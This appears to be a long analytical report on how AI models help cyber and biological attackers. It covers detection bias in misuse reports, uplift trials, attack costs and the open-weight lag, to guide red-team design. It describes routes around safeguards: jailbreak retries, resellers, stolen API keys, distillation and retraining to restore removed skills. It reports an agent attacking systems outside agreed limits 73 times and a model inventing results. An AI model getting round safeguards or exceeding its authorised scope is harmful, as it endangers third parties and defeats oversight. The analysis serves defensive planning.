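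One of the two remaining differences concerns flaws that nobody had documented. The criminals in Google's report, the hacktivist and the students' group all appear to have used AI to find or exploit such flaws, which would be a new ability for many attackers. OpenAI's finding probably described its users fairly in 2025, but it is too old to use for a red team at the end of 2026.

Launching an attack with an AI agent now takes less skill than it did. In November 2025, Klein called the software around the model the hardest part of the job. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that anyone could download frameworks that did much the same thing as that software, and two months later the NCSC named six of them. The NCSC also found that these frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might not be. A beginner with a downloaded agent is not yet equivalent to a spy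 who stays hidden for months. Anthropic's claim is about right for attacks on many poorly defended organisations at once, but the published cases don't establish it for an attack on one well-defended organisation.

Red team testers who play a low-level attacker should use a current agentic framework against everything the organisation exposes to the internet, because real attackers now do. The owner should also record whether the defenders noticed, since making enough noise to be detected is one of the few disadvantages these attackers still have.

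### Who is missing from the count

How much the attackers missing from the reports matter depends on how many there are, and an example shows how far off a count can be. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a company's model, 950 of them unskilled and 50 skilled. The company catches half of the unskilled ones but only 5% of the skilled ones.

| Group | Actual number | Chance of being caught | Expected number caught | Share of cases |
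|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 950 | 50% | 475 | 99.5% |
| Skilled | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 0.5% |

Skilled attackers make up 5% of all attackers but only about 0.5% of the reported cases. An analyst who assumed the cases were representative would underestimate the share of skilled attackers by a factor of ten, and might recommend a red team that was far too weak.

If the company improves its detection and catches 20% of the skilled attackers the next year, while nothing else changes, it catches ten of them and their share of cases rises to about 2%. The company could truthfully report that the share had roughly quadrupled, and readers would conclude that attackers were becoming more skilled, although the same 1,000 people were doing the same things. A similar change in detection could explain part of the rise from 33% to 56% in Anthropic's study, but nobody can tell how much without knowing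 how Anthropic's detection changed.

Choosing cases for publication can create the opposite error. If the imaginary company caught two skilled attackers in the first year and published its ten most striking cases, both would probably be among them. Skilled attackers would then make up 20% of the published cases, four times their real share. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", so they are a poor basis for estimating how common such attackers are, though they are still good evidence of what at least one attacker has managed to do.

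Each company also sees only part of what its own users do. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could not verify what people did outside its service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and that attackers may use different models at different stages. An attacker might ask one company's model for a harmless-looking piece of code, use another company's model to translate an email, and do the rest by hand, so neither company would see much to worry about. Counting accounts to estimate the number of attackers adds another error. One person can run several accounts, as a Russian-speaking operator described by OpenAI did, and a user with stolen access can look like the customer who lost it.

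Companies' own interests can also affect how they describe misuse. Anthropic ended its 2025 report on the espionage campaign by arguing that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defence, so a frightening case can also promote its product. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models gave criminals nothing new. These interests don't prove that the findings are wrong, but readers can give more weight to admissions that don't help the company, such as Anthropic's statements that Claude invented results and that better detection may have raised its figures.

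### Evidence from the victims' side

Incident responders, whom organisations call in after a break-in, start from the damage, so they can find attackers who never used a particular company's model or who used it without getting caught. Security researchers sometimes see even more when an attacker makes a mistake.

In 2026, an AI agent that a hacker in China had set up to find and attack vulnerable systems accidentally put the hacker's working files on the open internet. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, could read the hacker's settings, target lists and many of the logs. The agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek, and the hacker attempted to break into more than 460 targets. The hacker's Claude Code history held ten entries, nearly all of them checks that the connection worked. Anyone who had seen only those entries would have taken the hacker for a customer with technical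 trouble.

The files also showed which attacks had worked. In the recovered session, the agent chose its own targets and tried to exploit two sets of known flaws, but failed because the systems it found were not set up as the attacks required. The hacker succeeded with more conventional attacks, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 systems. Even a complete record of the hacker's conversations with DeepSeek would therefore have covered mainly the part of the operation that failed. AI may have helped with the successful part too, since the folders for developing attacks contained signs of OpenAI's Codex, but Unit 42 recovered no Codex chat logs.

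Outside evidence like this can also test how well an AI company catches attackers. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had already disabled an account it believed was this hacker's. One match proves little, but checking a long list of attackers would be valuable. In the imaginary example, suppose that responders identified 20 skilled attackers who had used the company's model, and the company found that it had banned only one of them. That would suggest a catch rate of 5%, so the two or three skilled attackers in the company's own count would imply a total of about 50. That total would be rough, because the company could easily have banned none or two of the 20. It would probably also be too low, since people who hide well from an AI company are likely to hide well from responders too.

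*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures. These findings are a useful check on the more dramatic cases from AI companies. But responders see what happened inside the victim's network, and an attacker who used a model elsewhere to write an email or study a program may leave no sign of it there.

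Defenders also find the most patient attackers late. According to Kutscher, the median intruder in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days. For espionage cases the median was 122 days, and some spies stayed for nearly 400. Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover a spy, they may have lost the record of how the spy got in. Most of the attacks the NCSC saw this autumn were ones that defenders could detect quickly. If spies broke in during the same months with better AI tools and more care, defenders might not discover half of them until well into 2027.

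## How much AI help raises an unskilled attacker

A misuse report can show what somebody did with a model, but not what they would have managed without it. Researchers call the difference uplift, and an owner needs to estimate it to decide how seriously to take unskilled attackers. If a model can supply all the skill a hobbyist lacks, the owner should test for hobbyists as though they were professionals, but that test would be too strong if the model supplies only part of the skill. The weak link between skill and risk among Anthropic's banned accounts doesn't show how much uplift the model gave, because the risk score mostly reflected what people asked for.

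### How an uplift trial works

Researchers measure uplift with randomized trials, like those used to test drugs. They recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets AI models, and the control group gets ordinary internet access, because an attacker without AI would still have search engines, textbooks and videos. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders who don't know who was in which group score the results against a standard set beforehand. Random assignment spreads talent and motivation roughly evenly, so a large enough gap between the groups is probably due to the models.

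Keeping the control group from using AI is harder than withholding a drug in a clinical trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that people in the control group can use a chatbot at home, and that search engines increasingly have AI built in. Either would make uplift look smaller than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a developer may update a model halfway through a study, and recommends fixing the version at the start.

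A trial that finds no significant difference (a "null result") is evidence against effects large enough that the trial would probably have detected them, but the models may still have made a smaller difference. The result applies only to the participants, task, amount of time and models tested.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant lab work. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use both, including the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with their safety filters switched off.

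The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher, and had to work out the steps and materials themselves. Three core tasks represented the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

These numbers are too small to show that the models made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial is much better evidence against a dramatic effect, because far more than four people would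 have finished if the models had turned most novices into competent virologists.

The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

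A long chain of tasks can hide an improvement in the individual steps. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance at each of three independent steps, and a model's help raises each chance to 50%. The chance of completing all three nearly doubles, from 6.4% to 12.5%. But with 76 people in each group, that means about five finishers without the model and nine or ten with it, a gap that luck alone could easily produce.

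The result surprised specialists, who had forecast success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. METR (2026), where one of the trial's senior researchers works, reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of the risk. The trial also gave later researchers a baseline for what novices can do alone. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters predicted a fivefold uplift in a future trial would go with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

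### The same models, at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems that can be solved at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did coding tasks either with or without them. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which are from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

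The models raised novices' adjusted accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, novices averaged 28% with models and 5% without, while the experts averaged 22%.

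The two studies reached different results mainly because they tested different things. In the desk study, novices could copy a correct answer from a screen. In the laboratory study, they had to carry out a procedure by hand, often several times, without contaminating anything. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. The main laboratory measure also required success at a series of steps, while the desk study required solving only one problem.

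Novices also struggle to recognise bad advice. The models often suggested the wrong DNA fragments to participants in Hong and colleagues' study, mistakes that an expert might have noticed. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

The desk study had one exception, a long virology task on which the group with models scored 53% and the group without them scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper for this task. They suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to search for the method. The result isn't conclusive, because an accidental omission from the instructions also affected the task.

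On many of the tests, the models did better alone than novices did with them. Both studies may therefore understate what a more practised user could do. In the laboratory, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work to the model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use doesn't seem to be enough by itself.

### Biology since mid-2025

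METR counted four launches of leading models during the laboratory trial. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release.

Developers have since become more worried. In a review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Treating them this way is a precaution based on several kinds of evidence, and doesn't mean that novices have succeeded in a laboratory. Anthropic now concentrates on whether a model can replace expert researchers or speed them up.

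Anthropic's trials for Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, used biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that the virology protocols they wrote with the model contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This difference is between two models, so it doesn't measure uplift over the internet. In a second trial, which *CB Threat Models* summarises, nobody produced a catastrophic plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and credible. By June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

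Models can now also do some of the work themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly run some biological design software on their own, whereas earlier chatbots could only explain the steps. This gives less skilled people access to the software and lets experts try far more designs. The mid-2025 trials are therefore a poor guide to how much computer-based work a novice can now delegate, though they remain the best public evidence about novices' hands-on lab work.

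### A hacking trial that went out of date in three months

The best controlled study of novice hackers is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which RAND carried out for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, ranging from novices to technical users, had eight hours to attempt hacking challenges. Half of them could use models such as o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as chatbots, and the rest worked without AI.

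The differences in completing a whole attack chain were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical users' by 5. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started and keep going. Half of the people with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three more attempts, so Aguirre and colleagues were partly measuring the models' safeguards.

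In April 2026, some of the same researchers (Sperisen and colleagues) gave the challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. They used simple prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process hung. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND published the human trial on 28 May, and the agent results made it out of date four weeks later, on 25 June.

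The second study had no control group or novice participants, but the baseline was very low, since almost nobody had solved the harder challenges with a chatbot and a full working day. Now anyone who can install the agent can probably solve them. Nothing comparable has happened in the laboratory, where a person still has to do the work. Later models are stronger still, and Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed the hacking performance of Mythos 5.

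### When the user already has some skill

It is less clear whether AI narrows the gap between weak and strong attackers or widens it. Aguirre and colleagues' figures on the easiest chain suggest that it narrows the gap, but technical users may have had less room to improve on an easy task. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a three-day hacking contest, where 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from the agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. But agents were not assigned at random, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in many ways.

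Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran a better-controlled test with people who had some experience of authorized hacking. They matched participants by experience into 20 pairs and gave a random member of each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network with an exposed outer part and protected inner parts. The agent also attacked the network once on its own.

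| | People without the agent | People with the agent | The agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 27 | 66 | 76 |
| Found something on the inner network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked something outside the agreed limits | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes, 73 times |

The agent alone found more weaknesses than the average person using it, but it never got into the inner network, while thirteen people using it did. This is weak evidence because the agent ran alone only once, and another run might have succeeded. If the pattern holds, though, a test that counts weaknesses will overrate an unattended agent, because an attacker who wants the payroll database needs one route to it more than 22 weaknesses elsewhere.

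Skilled people still mattered in other ways. The highest score in the study, 158, went to someone working without AI. People without AI also found 16 weaknesses, 11 of them serious, that nobody in the AI group found. Yu and colleagues noticed that people using the same model tended to follow similar routes, so a red team whose members all use one model may miss what an attacker with different habits would find.

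### Skills that a model supplies less well

Models are best at supplying knowledge, code and help with errors. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a small pilot before the large trial's results came out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they write that an untrained person's main barrier in biology is often skill rather than knowledge. Hong and colleagues' results fit that view for physical technique. Their trial did not test the ability to acquire materials, since participants had a stocked laboratory and never had to buy anything without arousing suspicion.

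Avoiding detection is also mostly untested. The hacking challenges that Claude Code solved had no defenders watching, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders. In Yu and colleagues' study, people were most useful for judging what to attack next. They stepped in 1,131 times, almost half the time to tell the agent what to do next. They intervened most often while trying to extend an attack they had already begun.

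The best evidence on planning comes from a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 527 people with a little relevant education wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group worked with an unnamed, unreleased model, another had only a search engine, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Technical experts graded the science, and specialists in terrorism and crime graded operational matters such as evading the police. None of the graders knew which plans had involved the model.

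Before the study, Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift as a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the grading scale in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Yet experts rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. A developer who checked only the quality of the model's answers would have reported danger in all four fields. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a second round the model no longer exceeded the limits.

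Models may be able to help with operational matters. For chemical plans, the model made no measurable difference to the science, but its help with operational details during revision came close to the threshold. The plans were assessed only on paper, and even an experienced police officer can only estimate whether a plan would escape notice.

In *Sandpaper Socks* (2025), Shoemaker, an adviser at the AI evaluation company Frontier Design, argues that scientific performance is necessary but not sufficient for measuring real risk, because operational details can change the result of a test. Judged only on science, a terrorist group would seem likely to choose the most lethal chemical. But if it also has to hide from the authorities and reach its target, it may prefer a less effective chemical, or give up on chemical weapons because something easier is available.

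Shoemaker's examples are hypothetical because much of Frontier Design's work is confidential, but Shoemaker identifies a weakness in most uplift trials. Gupta and colleagues gave participants the weapon, target and budget in advance, which made the plans easy to compare but left out the choice of weapon and target, which Shoemaker wants evaluations to cover. Such a trial can overstate the danger if real attackers would abandon the method, and understate it if a model would lead them to one that suits them better. Frontier Design therefore puts scientific and operational experts together in small teams, and sometimes adds science-fiction novelists to suggest methods that specialists wouldn't think of.

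### Choosing the people on the red team

An owner should now treat a hobbyist with an AI agent as a capable professional when the attack is on known weaknesses in systems that nobody is watching closely. The evidence doesn't support doing the same for long intrusions against alert defenders, or for laboratory work. In biology, it is sensible for now to assume that a novice can get expert-level answers but has only a beginner's practical skills in the lab, although a new laboratory trial could change that.

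*Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon study of six years of data from a student hacking competition, argues that students can now get the right answer without building the skill behind it. An attacker who relies on AI in this way loses most of their ability when a developer bans their account, whereas an expert loses only a tool. The ban achieves much less if the attacker can switch to an equally good model elsewhere.

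Who should be on the red team depends on what the owner wants to find out.

| Testers | What they measure | When to recruit them |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with models, plus novices with only the internet | How much missing skill the model replaces | When deciding whether weak attackers belong in a higher tier |
| Experts without models | What human skill finds alone | As a baseline, and to catch what model-assisted testers miss |
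| Experts with models | How far AI extends a capable group | When the likely attacker is a criminal syndicate or a state |

A red team that tests a model's safeguards needs more than one kind of expertise. A jailbreak specialist may get the model to answer a forbidden question but be unable to tell whether the answer is right. The owner can have the specialist obtain the answers, a novice try to use them on a harmless stand-in task, and a subject expert grade the outcome. If a biologist did all three jobs, the test would miss the difficulties a novice would have, because the biologist would correct the model's mistakes without thinking about it.

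Testing a handful of novices isn't enough to rule out success. If each has a 20% chance of succeeding, there is still about a one-in-three chance that five novices will all fail. It takes 14 novices to bring the chance of all failing below 5%. Even a 1% chance per person can matter when thousands might try. Ruling that out with the same confidence would require about 300 novices to all fail, nearly twice as many as took part in the laboratory trial.

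Experts using models need closer supervision than you might expect from looking at either alone. In Yu and colleagues' study, four of the 20 people with the agent each made between 85 and 133 attempts on systems they had no permission to attack. Criminals have no agreed limits, but a red team that strays onto a supplier's network could do serious damage, so the owner should use technical controls to block forbidden targets instead of relying on instructions.

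For hacking, the cheapest first step is to run a current agent alone, with prompts that a beginner could write. If it succeeds, a beginner using the agent could probably do the same, and the owner can spend the money on repairs instead of recruiting people for a test. If it fails, people may still get further with it, as they did on Yu and colleagues' inner network, so recruiting novices and experts is then worth the expense.

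## How soon attackers get models as good as the best

Attackers switch to a better model whenever one comes out, but a developer may offer customers the same model for a year, and a bank may rely on the same network for much longer. A red team that plays a beginner with an AI agent therefore has to decide how good a model to use. Some people would choose the model beginners use on the day of the test, since anything else involves guesswork. Others would match the red team to the attackers the owner expects before retiring the system, or at least before the next test.

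The dispute matters because strong models reach criminals fairly quickly. The models that are best at hacking are currently closed, but open-weight models of similar ability follow some months later. An owner can use this lag to estimate roughly how long it will be before attackers have today's best tools without the safeguards.

### Months behind

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched new open-weight models with closed ones that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. The leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

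AISI ran two kinds of test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a website. The easiest suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest usually need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Companies charge by the token, so this limit works like a budget.

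The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish by itself. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In each run, the model could use up to 100 million tokens and started with a foothold inside the network, and no defenders were watching.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models it resembled | Lag |
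|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | The best of their time | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few ranges but many short tasks. The results still suggest that a model can be close to the frontier on single skills and further behind when it has to sustain a long attack.

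The last row is an estimate dated 16 October 2026 from *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's tests differ from AISI's, so the higher figure doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general ability has averaged only four months since January 2026.

AISI also worked with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it "significantly below" the newest closed models. In one test, ExploitBench, a model must turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen,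 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

That large gap in scores could still reflect a lag of only a few months. Just three months before K3, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. A model four months behind the best in July would be level with the best models from before those jumps. The Decoder, a technology news site, also judged that K3's results fit a lag of four to seven months.

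### What the months leave out

The published figures compare open-weight models with closed models that people can already use. AI companies have stronger ones in-house, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing model than AISI and Epoch AI report. This matters if the owner fears a spy agency that could steal an unreleased model without waiting for an open-weight equivalent. It has little effect on when an ordinary criminal gets a model as good as today's public ones.

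Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes attackers who use open-weight models look further behind than they are. AISI did not tune its setup to each open-weight model, and acknowledges that it probably underestimated them slightly. An attacker with a few weeks to spare can get more out of a model by writing better software around it or retraining it.

Some developers have begun to weaken their own models, which makes the lag harder to measure. In October, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced the offensive skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. A test of the published version may therefore show a long lag, but an attacker could try to restore the missing skill by retraining, much as OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to look for its worst case. Restoring a skill is generally harder than removing a refusal, so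 Moonshot's step may help, but a red team would have to attempt the retraining to find out.

The same lag in months can also mean a small or large gap in ability, depending on how fast models are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

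With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little over half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. If the doubling time has since fallen to three months, a model seven months behind can handle tasks only a fifth as long. So attackers could stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability. They would also improve faster than before, which is what matters to defenders. At the 4.7-month rate, the tasks an attacker can give an open-weight model become nearly six times longer in a year.

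These estimates are rough. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the newest models solve almost all of them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the limit may hide part of the closed models' lead.

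### The network that fell at the first test

Today's best closed models give an idea of what attackers may have next spring. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a test on its hardest range so far, a simulated company that does sensitive research. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The work took five months, and AISI expected the range to stay difficult for some time.

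GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs without human help. It typically needed 15.4 hours, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its ranges before.

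The result is weaker evidence about attacks on a well-guarded company than the score alone would imply. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main limits. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The range was smaller than most corporate networks, and it had automated security controls but no security team to notice the intruder and respond. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login. This extra access was similar to the leg-ups that the ECB lets banks give their red teams.

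Another evaluation suggests that the most important of these limits is that Zero Energy did not test the models against close network monitoring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the older of the two models and found that it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with success rates of 52% and 51%, although the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra also failed against fully hardened targets. An organisation that watches its network closely therefore still has an advantage.

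OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the lag stays at 4 to 7 months, then sometime between mid-March and mid-June 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as Astra.

### What an attack costs

A strong model is of little use to an attacker who can't afford to run it. We can estimate roughly who could by comparing published costs with RAND's budgets, which start at $1,000 for an OC1 amateur.

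| Work done by a model | Cost of using the model | How many $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token run on a cyber range, with DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 |
| The same with GLM-5.2 | $46 | 21 |
| The same with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 11 |
| Breaking into Zero Energy, with GPT-6.2 Astra (median) | $168 | 5 |
| Turning a published Firefox repair into a working attack, with GLM-5.3 | About $1,000 | 1 |
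| Finding the attack on HAWK, with Claude Mythos Preview | About $100,000 | None |

The first three rows list prices for attempts, and the weaker models got stuck partway. But open-weight models are also cheaper when they succeed. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time.

The Firefox row concerns fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases. The NCSC warned in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between when a flaw is disclosed and when attackers first use it, which was already down to days. A professional in OC2 with $10,000 could now pay for about ten such attacks.

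HAWK, at the other end of the table, was a candidate American standard for digital signatures, designed to resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher for 60 hours, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. That looks like an amateur's project on RAND's scale in staff and time, but it cost ten times an OC2 budget. An OC3 syndicate with $1 million could pay for ten projects of that size, and an OC4 state operation could pay for a hundred.

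Money therefore no longer does much to keep the lower tiers from attacking a poorly watched network, but they still can't afford original research. The cost will probably fall, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy for 61% less than GPT-6 Astra. It would have to fall by 90% before an OC2 professional could afford something like the HAWK project. The professional would also need the skill to choose a promising target and recognise a real result, and the published cost doesn't cover that skill or the researcher's time.

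### Borrowed, stolen and copied models

Some attackers buy access to the newest closed models from resellers instead of waiting for open-weight models to catch up. The resellers open many accounts and pass on their customers' requests. The AI company sees only the reseller's accounts, so when it bans one, the reseller moves the customers to another. The NCSC listed illegal resellers and cheap open-weight models among the reasons AI-assisted attacks had become so cheap by November.

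Others use a stolen key, the string of characters an AI company uses to identify which customer to charge. The hacktivist in Anthropic's September report, for example, used stolen access to Claude. The sums in the table above don't hold for these attackers, because the victim pays for the tokens. An OC1 attacker with a large company's key could spend far more than $1,000 before anyone noticed the bill.

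Borrowed or stolen access gives attackers the newest models immediately, but with the safeguards still on. OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it sets stricter limits on accounts it considers higher-risk. An attacker can choose between the newest model, which refuses a lot and may send information back to its maker, and a model some months older that does neither. A red team should try both, since the better choice depends on how good the attacker is at jailbreaks.

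Illicit copying is slower and affects everybody. In a method called distillation, a company sends a closed model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so counting requests would not have exposed most of them. In the same month, Google's threat analysts described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to extract Gemini's reasoning.

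If the copier then publishes the weights, any attacker can use the copied model. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder suggested that this might explain why K3 was so far behind at hacking. One plausible mechanism is that when a closed model refuses to help with an attack, the copier gets no answer to learn from. Epoch AI found a longer lag in hacking than in general ability, which fits this idea but could have other explanations. If the idea is right, refusals delay open-weight hacking models as well as stopping individual users.

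### How long safeguards keep a capability scarce

Suppose a developer offers a closed model for T months, and open-weight models match it L months after its release. Its safeguards can keep that level of ability from attackers for about L months. During the remaining T − L months, anyone the safeguards block can download an equally capable model. If T is 12 and L is between 4 and 7, that period lasts 5 to 8 months.

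| Time in service (T) | Months left if L = 4 | Months left if L = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 0 |
| 12 months | 8 | 5 |
| 24 months | 20 | 17 |

The calculation makes several assumptions, and some are more doubtful than others:

- The closed model was among the best when it came out. If it was already three months behind, its safeguards buy only 1 to 4 months.
- The lag stays the same. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.
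- Models with equal test scores give equal help in a real attack. The network results above suggest that open-weight models may need longer to catch up on long attacks than on short tasks.
- Attackers switch immediately and can run the new model. The largest models need expensive hardware or a rented server. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less, so an amateur who wants complete privacy may have to wait longer.
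- The safeguards hold for the first L months. A widely shared jailbreak would end the protection early.

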